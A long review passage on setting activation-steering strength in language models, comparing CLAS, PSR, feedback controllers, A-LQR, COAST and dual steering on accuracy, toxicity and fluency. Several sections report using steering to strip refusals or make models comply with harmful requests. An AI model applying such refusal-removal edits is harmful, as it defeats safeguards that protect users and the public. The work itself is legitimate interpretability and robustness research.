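The main test covered four models and 11 tasks, with 50 new prompts per task. Some tasks concerned style, such as pompous vocabulary or positive sentiment. Others concerned behaviours, such as translating, reasoning step by step, avoiding repetition, and refusing or obeying harmful requests. A language model or an exact-match check scored each answer. Hsu and colleagues repeated the test with directions from three kinds of probe: logistic regression, the difference of means, and a recursive feature machine (RFM), which learns the directions in the activations that matter most for predicting the label. They also tested DSAS, the method that multiplies a constant by a probe's output. The table gives average accuracy over the 11 tasks.

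| Model | Direction | Fixed | DSAS | CLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | RFM | 51.3 | 49.0 | 58.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Logistic | 55.1 | 50.4 | 58.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Difference of means | 46.8 | 48.1 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RFM | 65.1 | 67.7 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Logistic | 66.3 | 64.6 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Difference of means | 69.0 | 67.7 | 82.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RFM | 73.8 | 75.4 | 83.6 |
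| Llama-3.1-8B | Logistic | 74.3 | 75.3 | 81.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Difference of means | 75.9 | 73.8 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | RFM | 74.4 | 76.6 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Logistic | 76.3 | 76.3 | 83.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Difference of means | 74.6 | 73.7 | 87.2 |

CLAS came first in all 12 comparisons, beating constant strength by 1.6 to 21.4 points. Each average covers 550 prompts, so the smallest margins could be due to chance, but most are too large for that.

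The gains from CLAS varied widely across tasks. With RFM directions, average accuracy over the four models rose from 42 to 76 per cent for step-by-step mathematics and from 59 to 94 per cent for avoiding repetition. It rose only from 86 to 87.5 per cent for positive sentiment and fell from 82 to 77 per cent for pompous vocabulary. A constant strength was already good enough for changing tone, the subject of the worked example. CLAS helped most on tasks where the model has to do different things at different points in an answer.

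DSAS beat the constant strength in five comparisons, tied in one and lost in six. Hsu and colleagues give two reasons why it gained so little. It uses one overall strength for all layers, although activation vectors are much longer in some layers than in others. Its gate is also trained to detect when steering is appropriate, not to choose an amount that steers well. The test probably mattered too. DSAS is mainly meant to protect inputs that need no steering, but every test prompt called for the behaviour, so a perfect gate would have stayed open and acted like a constant.

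The constant in these tests was a weaker baseline than it could have been. It used one coefficient for every layer of the model, whereas the usual procedure, set by Panickssery and colleagues, looks for the best single layer. Hsu and colleagues also tried a separate constant for each layer, trained on the same ten examples and with the same objective as CLAS. Accuracy was only 36 to 54 per cent, 11 to 24 points below the single constant they had found by search. The training objective therefore does not explain CLAS's success, since it also produces poor constants. But nobody searched for separate constants by judging the answers, so part of CLAS's lead may come from its freedom to treat layers differently.

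The side effects of CLAS varied with the target behaviour. It harmed average accuracy over all 11 tasks less than the constant did when Hsu and colleagues steered models towards step-by-step mathematics, but more in three of the four models when they steered towards refusing toxic requests. In Llama-3.1-70B, the average fell by 30 points with CLAS and by 8 with the constant. All ten training examples call for the behaviour, so the coefficient is not trained to fall to zero on prompts that should be left alone, which may explain the greater harm.

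### Imitating a prompt

Simply asking Qwen2.5-7B for the behaviour in the prompt worked about as well as CLAS, or better, on nine of the 11 tasks. The exceptions were the two tasks about refusal. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) therefore measured how an instruction changes a model's activations and tried to reproduce that change.

They began with an answer that the model had written under an instruction, such as an instruction to be sycophantic. They ran the model over this answer twice, once with the instruction in the prompt and once without it. The words of the answer were the same both times, so the difference at token i is the instruction's effect there:

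Δᵢ = hᵢ(with the instruction) − hᵢ(without it).

This difference was large at some tokens and almost zero at others, in several models and for several traits. Attention may explain the variation. An answer token can receive information from the instruction only through attention, and the weight on the instruction depends on how well a vector from the instruction matches one from the token's own activation. The activation should therefore contain clues about how much the instruction will affect it.

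Heyman and Vandeputte use those clues in their Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) models. The edit is

h′ = h + αλ(h)z, with λ(h) = ReLU(w·h + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and α is an overall strength. The coefficient has the same form as in CLAS, except that it can be exactly zero for many tokens and is never negative. PSR can also reproduce a floor. If z is v, α is 1, w is −v and b is the minimum f, the edit becomes max(f − p, 0)v.

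PSR learns its direction z along with the coefficient, whereas CLAS takes its direction from a probe. PSR trains only on coherent answers in which the instruction worked, so that the model does not copy failures. One training objective matches the activations that the instruction produced, in the edited layer and all later ones. The other makes the instructed answer more probable. PSR has a single-layer version and an all-layer version, which trains the edits for every layer together.

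Heyman and Vandeputte first tested three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They adjusted the overall strength until the steered text was as coherent as text from an ordinary instruction, then compared trait scores out of 100. All the trained methods in the table learned to match activations.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, one layer, difference of means | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
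| Constant, one layer, trained vector | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant, all layers, trained vectors | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

When only one layer was edited, varying the coefficient between tokens raised the score by 9 to 25 points. When every layer was edited, a constant coefficient did about as well as PSR, and both usually beat the instruction. Training the vectors and editing all the layers mattered more here than varying the coefficient.

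The second test used 12 kinds of formatting instruction from IFEval, which were left out of the prompt so that the steering had to supply them. With steering in one layer, models followed 55 to 66 per cent of the instructions under PSR, depending on the model, and 11 to 19 per cent under the constant. With edits at every layer, PSR did better than the constant in three of the four models. These results may understate how well a constant can work, because Heyman and Vandeputte kept the overall strength at 1 and let training set the length of the vector. In the CLAS experiments, single constants trained to make good answers more probable scored 16 to 28 points below constants chosen by search.

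On AxBench, with 500 concepts for each of two Gemma 2 models, the all-layer version of PSR scored 0.87 and 1.12 out of 2. The corresponding constant-strength versions scored 0.78 and 1.05, and prompting scored 0.73 and 1.08. In the smaller model, PSR expressed the concept more clearly than prompting did, but its answers were less relevant. The single-layer results depended on the training objective. When trained to match activations, the constant-strength version and PSR tied at 0.90 in the larger model.

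A further measurement, by Heyman and Vandeputte, helps explain why constant strengths do so well. They compared each method's effect on the activations with the instruction's effect. At the layer they edited, single-layer steering resembled the instruction less than no steering did, but in later layers it resembled the instruction more than no steering did. It seems that later layers can partly correct an edit that was too strong at some tokens and too weak at others.

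### Whether a learned coefficient is just fine-tuning

Training a coefficient on example outputs resembles a small fine-tune. For Llama-3.1-8B, CLAS learns about 131,000 parameters, 4,097 for each of 32 layers. Someone who chose steering because a vector and a strength are easy to inspect may feel that this gives up the main advantage.

Hsu and colleagues reply that the direction found by the probe doesn't change, so people still know what it represents. They tested this by comparing their method with two established fine-tuning methods, LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the weights, and ReFT, which trains a small edit to the activations. For each method, they projected activations onto its direction and checked how well the projection indicated whether a prompt contained the concept. Chance was about 50 per cent.

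| Direction | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| CLAS, from the RFM probe | 93–97% | 98–99% |
| LoRA | 70–74% | 90–97% |
| ReFT | 68–74% | 89–96% |
| Random | 66–68% | 85–96% |

The directions that CLAS uses are clearly readable, while the fine-tuned directions are only slightly more readable than random ones. But CLAS could hardly fail this test, since its directions come from a probe trained to detect the concept. The test also leaves out the sensing vector, which contains everything CLAS learned from the example outputs.

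Another experiment by Hsu and colleagues supports the objection. They replaced the probe's directions with random ones and trained new sensing vectors. Accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B was 72 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for a constant along the probe's directions and 32 per cent for a constant along a random direction. Even changing only one entry of the activation at each layer gave 64 per cent. A learned coefficient can therefore produce the right behaviour through a direction unrelated to that behaviour. Knowing what v represents then helps less in predicting what the edit will do than it would with a constant, and an auditor would need to interpret the sensing vectors too.

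The direction still mattered, since proper directions scored 12 to 22 points higher than random ones of the same kind, and random directions had almost no effect on some tasks, such as summarising. CLAS also behaved differently from fine-tuning. Steering towards obeying harmful requests lowered average accuracy over the 11 tasks by 1 to 19 points with CLAS and by 45 to 67 with LoRA. The accuracy advantage of CLAS was clearest when examples were scarce. It beat both fine-tuning methods on the three larger models with ten examples, but LoRA was ahead on both of the smaller Llama models with 100. The same reply to the objection does not work for PSR, because PSR trains its direction as well.

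### Correcting the strength by its effect on the next word

Feedback methods need no example answers for learning a coefficient. An early one is Dynamic Activation Composition, which Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, designed for steering several properties together, such as language and formality. Before each new token, it computes the next-token probabilities without steering and again with a strong push of α = 2. It keeps only the most likely tokens from the two lists and sets the strength to

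α = min(KL(P₀ ‖ P₂), 2),

where P₀ and P₂ are the unsteered and steered probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ.

Suppose the goal is to make the model answer in Italian and only two tokens are likely, one English and one Italian. At the start of the answer, the Italian token has a probability of 0.05 without steering and 0.95 with it. The divergence is 2.65, so the strength is capped at 2. A few words later the model is already writing Italian, and the Italian token has a probability of 0.90 without steering and 0.95 with it. The divergence is now 0.02, and steering almost stops.

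Scalena and colleagues saw the same pattern in Mistral 7B, where the strength usually fell sharply after the first few tokens. Stopping on a fixed schedule was riskier. When they steered only the first token towards Italian, the model began with "Due", Italian for "two", but continued in English with "Due to the arid climate". In most tests that combined two properties, the feedback rule gave the best balance between control and fluency, but they tested only one model and measured fluency only by perplexity.

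A weakness of the rule is that it measures how much steering changes the next word, but not whether the change is an improvement. If a push of 2 would turn the text into nonsense, the divergence is large, so the rule applies strong steering. The rule is also slow, because the model has to process each token at least twice.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, treat a large change as a warning. Their method, DIRECTER, accepts the steered model's favourite token only if

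P₀(steered favourite) ≥ β · P₀(unsteered favourite).

If β is 0.5 and the unsteered model's most likely token has a probability of 0.6, the steered model's most likely token must have a probability of at least 0.3 under the unsteered model. If it has less, DIRECTER halves the number of steered layers and tries again, and it leaves that token unsteered if no attempt passes. It also skips the steered run when the unsteered model's second most likely token falls below the threshold, which keeps the loss of speed to about 16 per cent.

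DIRECTER strengthens the model's attention to the instruction instead of adding a steering vector, so it is only indirect evidence about steering strength. Its results do show that rejection can prevent a loss of accuracy. On mathematics problems with formatting rules, the model without steering got the format right 79 per cent of the time and solved 83 per cent of the problems. An earlier attention-steering method without rejection got the format right 99 per cent of the time but solved only 48 per cent of the problems. DIRECTER also reached 99 per cent on format and solved 87 per cent.

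### Controllers that work from layer to layer

Engineers have long used feedback to hold a temperature or a speed at a chosen value, usually with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* applies the idea across the layers of a model. The error at layer k is the gap between the mean activations of the target and source groups, written r(k), and the steering vector is

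u(k) = K_P r(k) + K_I (r(0) + … + r(k−1)) + K_D (r(k) − r(k−1)).

The three terms do different jobs:

- The proportional term responds to the current gap. Ordinary steering with a difference of means uses only this term.
- The integral term adds up the gaps at earlier layers, so it keeps pushing if a small gap persists.
- The derivative term responds to the change since the previous layer, and reduces the push when the gap is closing quickly.

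If the gaps at three successive layers are 6, 4 and 3, and the three gains are 1, 0.1 and 0.05, the push at the third layer is 3 + 0.1 × 10 − 0.05 × 1 = 3.95.

The paper proves that a proportional term alone leaves a residual error when the layers keep disturbing the activations. To show this, it tracks how much of the original gap between the steered group and the target remains at each layer. A positive value means the group is still short of the target, and a negative value means it has gone past. Overshoot is the size of the first dip below zero. In a randomly initialised model with 150 layers, and in Qwen2.5-3B, the proportional controller settled above zero. Adding the integral term removed the residual error but first caused a large overshoot, which adding the derivative term reduced. The overshoot in these plots therefore came from the integral term, not from ordinary steering.

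This overshoot also differs in kind from the one in the worked example. The controller's error is a difference between group means, and the method computes its vectors from training prompts before anyone uses the model. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, point out that this makes the method effectively open-loop, meaning that nothing measured on the current input changes the edit. Simply adding the controller's output shifts A, B and C by the same amount, so A can still end below the usual range and C above it.

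In the paper's own tests, the controller worked a little better than simpler methods. It reduced toxic continuations from Llama 3 8B from 5.8 to 0.7 per cent, while the best alternative, a proportional method called Mean-AcT, reduced them to 1.2 per cent. In jailbreaking tests on five models, success rates were 1.6 to 5.8 points higher than with an ordinary difference of means. Accuracy on MMLU fell by one or two points in the toxicity tests. The researchers chose the gains one at a time and note that this may have missed better combinations.

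### Planning for the later layers

To close the loop, Skifstad and colleagues measure the projection at every layer as the model runs. Their method, A-LQR, normally edits only the most recent token, by

u = (t − p)Kv,

where t is the target at that layer. If the matrix K left v unchanged, this would be the ordinary target rule. K comes from the linear quadratic regulator, a standard engineering method that minimises the sum of two costs over all the remaining layers. One cost, weighted by Q, is for missing the target, and the other, weighted by R, is for making large edits. The calculation uses an estimate of how each layer passes on a small change, so it can push less where later layers will amplify the edit.

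In the simplest case, the activation is a single number and only one layer remains, which passes changes on unaltered. Then K = Q/(Q + R). If Q is three times R, K is 0.75, so each input moves three quarters of the way to its target, as in the earlier compromise. In a real model, K is a large matrix, so the edit may not point exactly along v.

K should differ for every activation, but recomputing it for every token would be too slow. Skifstad and colleagues found that a given layer responds to small changes in similar ways for different prompts, especially in the early and late layers, so they compute K once for each layer. They set the target to λ‖d‖, a multiple of the gap between the group means. This target is measured from zero, not from neutral text, so in the worked example λ = 1 gives a target of 6, although the mean for text with the feature is 8.

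They compared several methods on 1,000 prompts that tend to produce toxic text, repeating the test five times. They tuned every method to reduce toxicity without making the text repetitive. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations, with perplexity in brackets. Setpoint-PID is their own version of the PID controller, which measures the projection while the model runs.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
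|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.16 (9.0) | 5.14 (6.7) | 3.26 (8.3) |
| Constant addition | 1.10 (11.4) | 0.56 (12.6) | 0.16 (10.8) |
| Mean-AcT | 0.50 (8.7) | 0.72 (7.9) | 3.64 (10.0) |
| Original PID controller | 0.86 (8.2) | 0.70 (7.6) | 3.52 (9.0) |
| Setpoint-PID | 0.80 (11.7) | 0.66 (8.1) | 0.60 (8.2) |
| A-LQR | 0.18 (12.3) | 0.12 (8.4) | 0.12 (9.0) |

A-LQR had the lowest toxicity in all three models, although it had the highest perplexity in Gemma. In Qwen, toxicity was nearly as low with constant addition, but MMLU accuracy fell from 79 to 61 per cent, while A-LQR kept it at 79. The original PID controller had no consistent advantage over Mean-AcT in this test, and neither reduced toxicity in Qwen.

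Steering for truthfulness reduced general ability more. In Qwen 2.5 32B, A-LQR raised a combined score for truth and informativeness from 55 to 85, but MMLU accuracy fell from 83 to 75 per cent. Planning helped only when the target was demanding. On a set of highly toxic prompts with λ at 1, Setpoint-PID reduced toxicity in Gemma 2 2B to 4.5 per cent and A-LQR reduced it to 12.4 per cent. With λ at 2, Setpoint-PID reduced toxicity to zero but its text became incoherent, whereas A-LQR reduced it to 2.4 per cent and its text was about as varied as the unsteered model's.

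These controllers require more computation than a constant strength. A-LQR reduced generation speed by 23 to 32 per cent. Its matrices added 2 gigabytes to the 9.6 that Llama 8B needed, and 4.7 to the 17.3 that Qwen 14B needed. By comparison, CLAS needs one extra dot product per layer for each token. A-LQR also needs tuning, because its results are sensitive to Q, R and λ.

A-LQR gets its feedback from a projection, not from the text. This caused a problem when Skifstad and colleagues used it to stop models from refusing harmful requests. In Qwen 2.5 14B, it eliminated refusals on 104 test prompts, but only 69 per cent of the answers did what the prompt asked. The rest neither refused nor complied. Applying the same correction to every token instead of just the last one raised compliance to 97 per cent.

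## Whether fluency is lost because the amount is wrong for the input

Protecting fluency is one of the main reasons for setting the amount of steering separately for each input. In the worked example, adding 6 brings A to 7, which is inside the usual range, and C to 15. If text becomes garbled because projections go too high, the output for C should lose fluency but the output for A should not. Adding only as much as each input needs should then prevent most of the loss.

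The other explanation is that the direction of the edit causes the loss of fluency. The vector v is an estimate and may include incidental differences between the two sets of texts, such as topic. Even an accurate v may move activations away from those that real text produces, because it changes one property and leaves the others at values that rarely occur with the new one. If the direction is the cause, A loses fluency too, although it got the right amount.

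Targets and gates address a steering strength that is wrong for the input, while better directions address a flaw in the direction itself. There is little direct evidence about which problem causes the loss of fluency, partly because few evaluations of steering measure coherence, as Herbster and colleagues point out.

### How quality falls as strength grows

In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with a separate input for steering and tested ordinary steering vectors for comparison. They used 100 concepts from AxBench, with ten instructions each, and computed each concept's vector as a difference of means from 144 examples. The steering factor multiplies the largest projection that the concept reached in those examples. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 2. In the table, the first number is the concept score and the second is the harmonic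 mean of the fluency and instruction scores.

| Factor | Pythia-2.8B-SFT | Qwen2.5-3B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 / 1.44 | 0.29 / 1.77 | 0.29 / 1.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 / 1.01 | 0.31 / 1.78 | 0.32 / 1.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.82 / 0.25 | 0.33 / 1.77 | 0.34 / 1.59 |
| 1 | 0.96 / 0.09 | 0.61 / 1.47 | 0.80 / 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.04 / 0.05 | 0.97 / 0.47 | 0.89 / 0.19 |
| 6 | 1.11 / 0.03 | 0.83 / 0.06 | 0.27 / 0.01 |

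In Pythia, going from 0.2 to 0.4 raised the concept score from 0.50 to 0.82 and cut the combined score from 1.01 to 0.25. The concept score then kept rising although almost no readable text was left, because the judge still found words related to the concept. The judge was stricter than people about fluency. It gave a 1 to 73 of the 150 rated answers that a person gave a 2, so the table may exaggerate moderate losses. The collapse is real, since people also gave low ratings to the answers the judge scored 0.

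Expressing the concept does not by itself damage the text. When Castillo and colleagues asked Qwen in the prompt to express the concept, its output scored 1.19 for the concept and 1.70 for quality. Steering with any factor of 1.5 or more scored worse on both.

The direction also made a difference. On SmolLM3, with constant strength, the difference of means at a factor of 1 and a probe's direction at a factor of 2 both had a combined score of 0.69, but their concept scores were 0.80 and 0.51. Steering along the difference of means therefore produced much more of the concept for the same loss of quality.

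Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered the summaries that 13 models wrote of chats, news articles and scientific papers. The models had between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. They steered for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability with strengths from −5 to 5, where 1 is the full gap between the group means. A strength of 1 therefore corresponds to adding 6 in the worked example. To check their automatic measures, they had a language model rate 250 summaries from 0 to 1. These are the ratings for steering towards simpler language:

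| Strength | Faithfulness | Fluency | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

Simplicity had already peaked at a steering strength of 0.5, so the losses at higher strengths brought no further gain in simplicity. Braun and colleagues describe two stages of decline. First the model invents facts that fit the property being steered, such as happy events that are not in the article. At higher strengths it repeats words associated with the direction. Sentiment steering led to more invented facts than readability steering, and larger models tolerated stronger steering.

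These curves are weaker evidence about individual inputs than they may seem. At a strength of 1, where C would be at 15, fluency fell by only 0.05, so at most about one summary in 20 could have collapsed completely. At a strength of 2, A would be at 13, B at 17 and C at 21. The steep decline therefore happens where the constant is too large for every input, and a smaller constant would prevent it.

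The same relative strength can also damage text to very different degrees. In Llama 8B, toxicity steering damaged the text badly above a strength of 1, while sentiment steering did less damage and only at higher strengths. This suggests that the direction matters, though safety training may also make the model resist toxicity in a way that breaks the text.

Braun and colleagues tested the first explanation more directly by not steering any token whose projection already exceeded the mean for text with the feature. This rule would leave C unchanged. In Gemma 4B, it reduced the damage but usually weakened the effect too, as a smaller constant would. For sentiment in chat summaries, the damage fell with no average loss of effect, as the first explanation predicts. But this is one result among several, and they did not test a smaller constant with the same average effect.

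Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested more kinds of behaviour. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 targets, including personality traits, deception, punctuation habits, and personas such as pirates and Marie Curie, with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 0 to 100 for trait expression, coherence and relevance. For most targets, the trait score peaked at a low or moderate coefficient and then fell, while coherence and relevance declined steadily. Coherence averaged 49 with steering and about 88 with prompting. If the steering average includes the strongest settings, this gap overstates how much coherence is lost at a well-chosen coefficient.

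Some failures seem to come from the direction of the steering vector. Steering scored 90.8 for personality traits, slightly above the 87.9 for prompting the same model. For public figures, it scored 51.4, compared with 89.1 for prompting. Bas and Novak think a vector can shift a model's style but cannot supply the facts needed to imitate a particular person. If so, changing the strength would not fix the imitations of public figures.

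They also found, for a vegan persona, that vectors built from more examples worked at higher coefficients before quality collapsed. This could be because averaging over more examples removes harmful noise from the direction. But removing noise also shortens the vector, as they observed, so the same coefficient gives a smaller edit. A comparison at equal edit length would show which effect mattered.

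### What the theory of steering strength predicts

Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain part of this pattern without assuming that steered activations are abnormal. Their simplified model has no layers, only one activation for each context. It scores each possible next word by the dot product of that activation with the word's own vector, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. They assume that each concept is a separate set of words, that a context contains words from only one concept, and that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. The steering vector is the full difference of means, d, so a strength of 1 again means one gap.

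Under these assumptions, a word's score is the logarithm of its probability plus a constant shared by all words. Adding αd therefore raises the score of word z by αM(z), up to another shared constant, where

M(z) = (average of log p(z) over contexts with the feature) − (average of log p(z) over contexts without it).

M(z) is large for words that are typical of the feature. The probability after steering is

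p_α(z) = p(z)e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(y)e^(αM(y)),

with the sum over all words y. A word becomes more likely as long as its M is above the current average, weighted by the words' probabilities. That average rises with α, so most words eventually fall behind and start to decline. Suppose there are only three words, with M equal to 2, 1 and 0:

| Strength α | "delighted" (M = 2) | "pleasant" (M = 1) | "the" (M = 0) |
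|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The probability of "pleasant", a cheerful word, peaks near a strength of 1 and then falls as "delighted" becomes more likely. The combined probability of the two cheerful words rises from 0.30 to 0.65, 0.91 and 0.98, which is the upper part of the S-curve that the theory predicts for a concept. By α = 3, nine words in ten would be "delighted", much like the repetition that Braun and colleagues saw at high strengths.

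The theory also gives some support to the first explanation. If the context is already cheerful and the three words start at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a strength of 1 takes "delighted" to 0.78, compared with 0.37 in the neutral context, and "pleasant" declines from the start. The same strength therefore brings the model much closer to repeating a single word in the cheerful context than in the neutral one.

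For cross-entropy, the measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, the theory gives an increase of about

½α² × (variance of M),

for small α. The variance is over the words that the model expects in each context, averaged over contexts. There is no term in α alone because training has already minimised the cross-entropy. Both explanations have a place in this formula. The strength enters through α², and the direction enters through the variance, which is larger if the vector also shifts the scores of irrelevant words.

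The proof that steering always raises cross-entropy does not show that steering always makes the writing less fluent. A model steered to be cheerful should predict gloomy text worse, even if every sentence it writes is perfect.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the predictions using 12 concepts on 11 models, from a one-layer model with 9 million parameters to one with 8 billion. The clearest results were for cross-entropy, measured on a million tokens of web text. In every model, it rose as the strength moved away from zero in either direction and flattened out at large strengths. The rise and fall in the probabilities of individual words also appeared across models, though in early layers those words were less related to the concept.

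The S-curve for the whole concept held up less well. They estimated it by sampling 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and having a language model judge whether each completion expressed the concept. The predicted shape appeared more often than not. Some exceptions occurred at strengths where the most likely token was a punctuation mark, and the text broke down without becoming more expressive. The judge caused some of the others. For example, when they steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, and stricter instructions removed much of the resulting bump in the curve.

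The judge accepted any word related to the concept, even in nonsensical text. This may explain why these curves usually keep rising, while Bas and Novak, who used a separate rubric for each trait, found that theirs peaked and then declined.

The formula for validity decay in *Why Steering Works* fits either explanation. It assumes no particular shape for the region of ordinary activations, and both the input's starting point and the direction of the edit affect how soon validity starts to decay.

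### Changing the route and keeping the amount

An experiment can separate the explanations by holding the amount of the feature fixed and changing the rest of the edit. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, do this with COAST. It scales each activation to length 1, so that its projection onto v is the cosine of the angle between them. The user picks a target cosine c. Many activations of length 1 have that cosine, and COAST looks for the one that disturbs other features least:

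minimise (h′ − h)ᵀΣ(h′ − h) subject to v·h′ = c and ‖h′‖ = 1.

The quantity to minimise measures how much the edit changes the activation's projections onto other features. For a feature f, the change is f·(h′ − h). Averaging its square over all other features gives the expression above, with Σ equal to the average of ffᵀ. Nobody has a full list of a model's features, so COAST sets Σ to the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text instead. Moving along a direction then increases the quantity more if ordinary activations have large components along it. After the edit, COAST restores the activation's original length.

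If movement in every direction is penalised equally, the best edit is a rotation towards v that stops when the cosine reaches c, known as spherical linear interpolation (Slerp). When the penalty differs by direction, COAST starts from the Slerp answer and uses gradient descent to move to points with the same cosine but a lower penalty. Nguyen and colleagues prove that an idealised version with infinitely small steps reaches the best point.

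As an invented example, suppose an activation has a cosine of 0 with v and components of 0.8 and 0.6 along two other directions, and movement along the first is predicted to do nine times as much damage as movement along the second. The target cosine is 0.6. Slerp shrinks both components in proportion, to 0.64 and 0.48, with a predicted damage of 0.24. The edit with the least predicted damage keeps more of the first component, leaving about 0.73 and 0.33, and halves the damage to 0.12 for the same amount of steering. Both damage figures leave out the change along v, which is the same for the two edits.

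Nguyen and colleagues used steering to make four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters comply with harmful requests, and measured the models' accuracy on six benchmarks of 100 questions each. COAST preserved much more accuracy than adding a constant vector, up to 20 percentage points more at the same rate of successful jailbreaks. In Gemma-2-9B, a constant vector strong enough to make the model comply with 30 to 40 per cent of requests reduced performance by 10 to 20 per cent.

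The comparison with Slerp is more informative, because the two methods used the same range of angles and differed mainly in the route. Averaged over those angles, COAST's success rate differed from Slerp's by −0.7 to +2.1 points, and its average accuracy by −0.3 to +0.3. Its perplexity was at most 0.11 lower. The clearest benefit was on school mathematics, where COAST's accuracy was 0.3 to 2.3 points higher.

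COAST's large advantage over the constant is weak evidence that the direction caused the loss of fluency, because Slerp gets nearly the same results without correcting for other features. Unlike the constant, Slerp preserves the activation's length and moves each activation according to where it started, and either difference could explain the gain. The small gap between COAST and Slerp could mean that disturbing other features matters little here, or that hhᵀ is a poor measure of which features matter.

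Nguyen and colleagues also report that accuracy in Qwen2.5-14B fell as their measure of damage rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on all six benchmarks. They calculated the correlations across two methods at many strengths. A stronger edit raises the measure and lowers accuracy, so the two would be correlated under either explanation.

Dual steering gives better evidence that the right amount can still do harm. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, developed it for a model's last layer, where the probability of word y is proportional to e^(h·u_y) and u_y is the vector for that word. A linear probe w predicts the concept from w·h, and the aim is to bring w·h′ to a chosen value c. Adding a multiple of w does this with the smallest change to the activation. Dual steering looks for the smallest change to the word probabilities instead:

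minimise KL(P ‖ P′) subject to w·h′ = c,

where P and P′ are the probabilities before and after the edit.

Write m(h) for the average of the word vectors, weighted by their probabilities. The divergence changes with h′ at the rate m(h′) − m(h). At the minimum, this must be parallel to w, since otherwise a small step that kept w·h′ at c would reduce the divergence further. So

m(h′) = m(h) + sw

for some number s. The average word vector moves in a straight line along w, while the activation usually follows a curve. To trace that curve, Park and colleagues take small steps in the direction Δ that solves

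(Cov + εI)Δ = w,

where Cov is the covariance of the word vectors under the current probabilities. The small number ε keeps the equation solvable when the model is nearly certain of the next word.

Suppose the text so far is "He is my", and the next word has a probability of 0.6 of being "father" and 0.4 of being "friend". An ideal change from male to female would give "mother" 0.6 and leave "friend" at 0.4. Park and colleagues prove that dual steering comes as close as possible to this ideal when words pair up neatly in this way and the probe is exact. Adding w can reach the same probe value but also make "friend" more likely.

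Experiments compared dual steering with ordinary vector addition on Gemma-3-4B, using concepts such as changing a verb to the third person or English to French, and on a model that matches images to text. The two edits were compared at the same probability of the target concept, so each input had as much of the concept under one edit as under the other. Adding the vector still changed the other probabilities more. It often moved probability from the relevant pairs to unrelated words and changed the ranking of those words. For a text ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", dual steering replaced "maintain" and "operate" with "maintains" and "operates", while ordinary addition also made "to" much more likely partway through the change.

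This harm cannot come from giving the input the wrong amount of steering. However, it was smaller when Park and colleagues used the usual steering vector, the difference of mean activations. With that vector, ordinary addition kept the total probability of the relevant pairs fairly steady for several concepts and mainly disturbed the ranking of other words. The experiments also covered only the last layer and one prediction at a time, so they do not show whether a whole paragraph would read worse.

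### Returning edited activations to the normal range

Another way to test the second explanation is to repair the activation after steering and see whether the text improves. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) does this by passing each steered activation through a diffusion model, which has learned to turn noise into realistic activations. In an untuned version of Llama 8B, the text was more fluent at the same concept score than with steering alone. The steering vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, and often had to be about as long as the activation itself or longer.

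The improvement fits the second explanation, since the push was the same and only the repair was added. But the repair may also have lowered projections that were too high. For example, it might return C from 15 to 11 while making its other properties more normal, and better text would then be evidence for both explanations. Measuring p before and after the repair would help separate them.

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes a model whose later layers keep only the strongest features of each activation, so they can discard unusual components that steering adds. The model's best concept score was about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for an ordinary model, and its fluency fell more slowly as steering strength increased. This is the expected result if unusual components reduce fluency. However, the two models differ in architecture, so discarding these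 components may not explain the whole gap.

*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), which steers a random selection of tokens, adds several safeguards that keep activations close to their normal range. Turning them on improved fluency without changing the steering. Because the safeguards include a penalty on repeated words, some of the improvement may have come from correcting the output rather than the activations.

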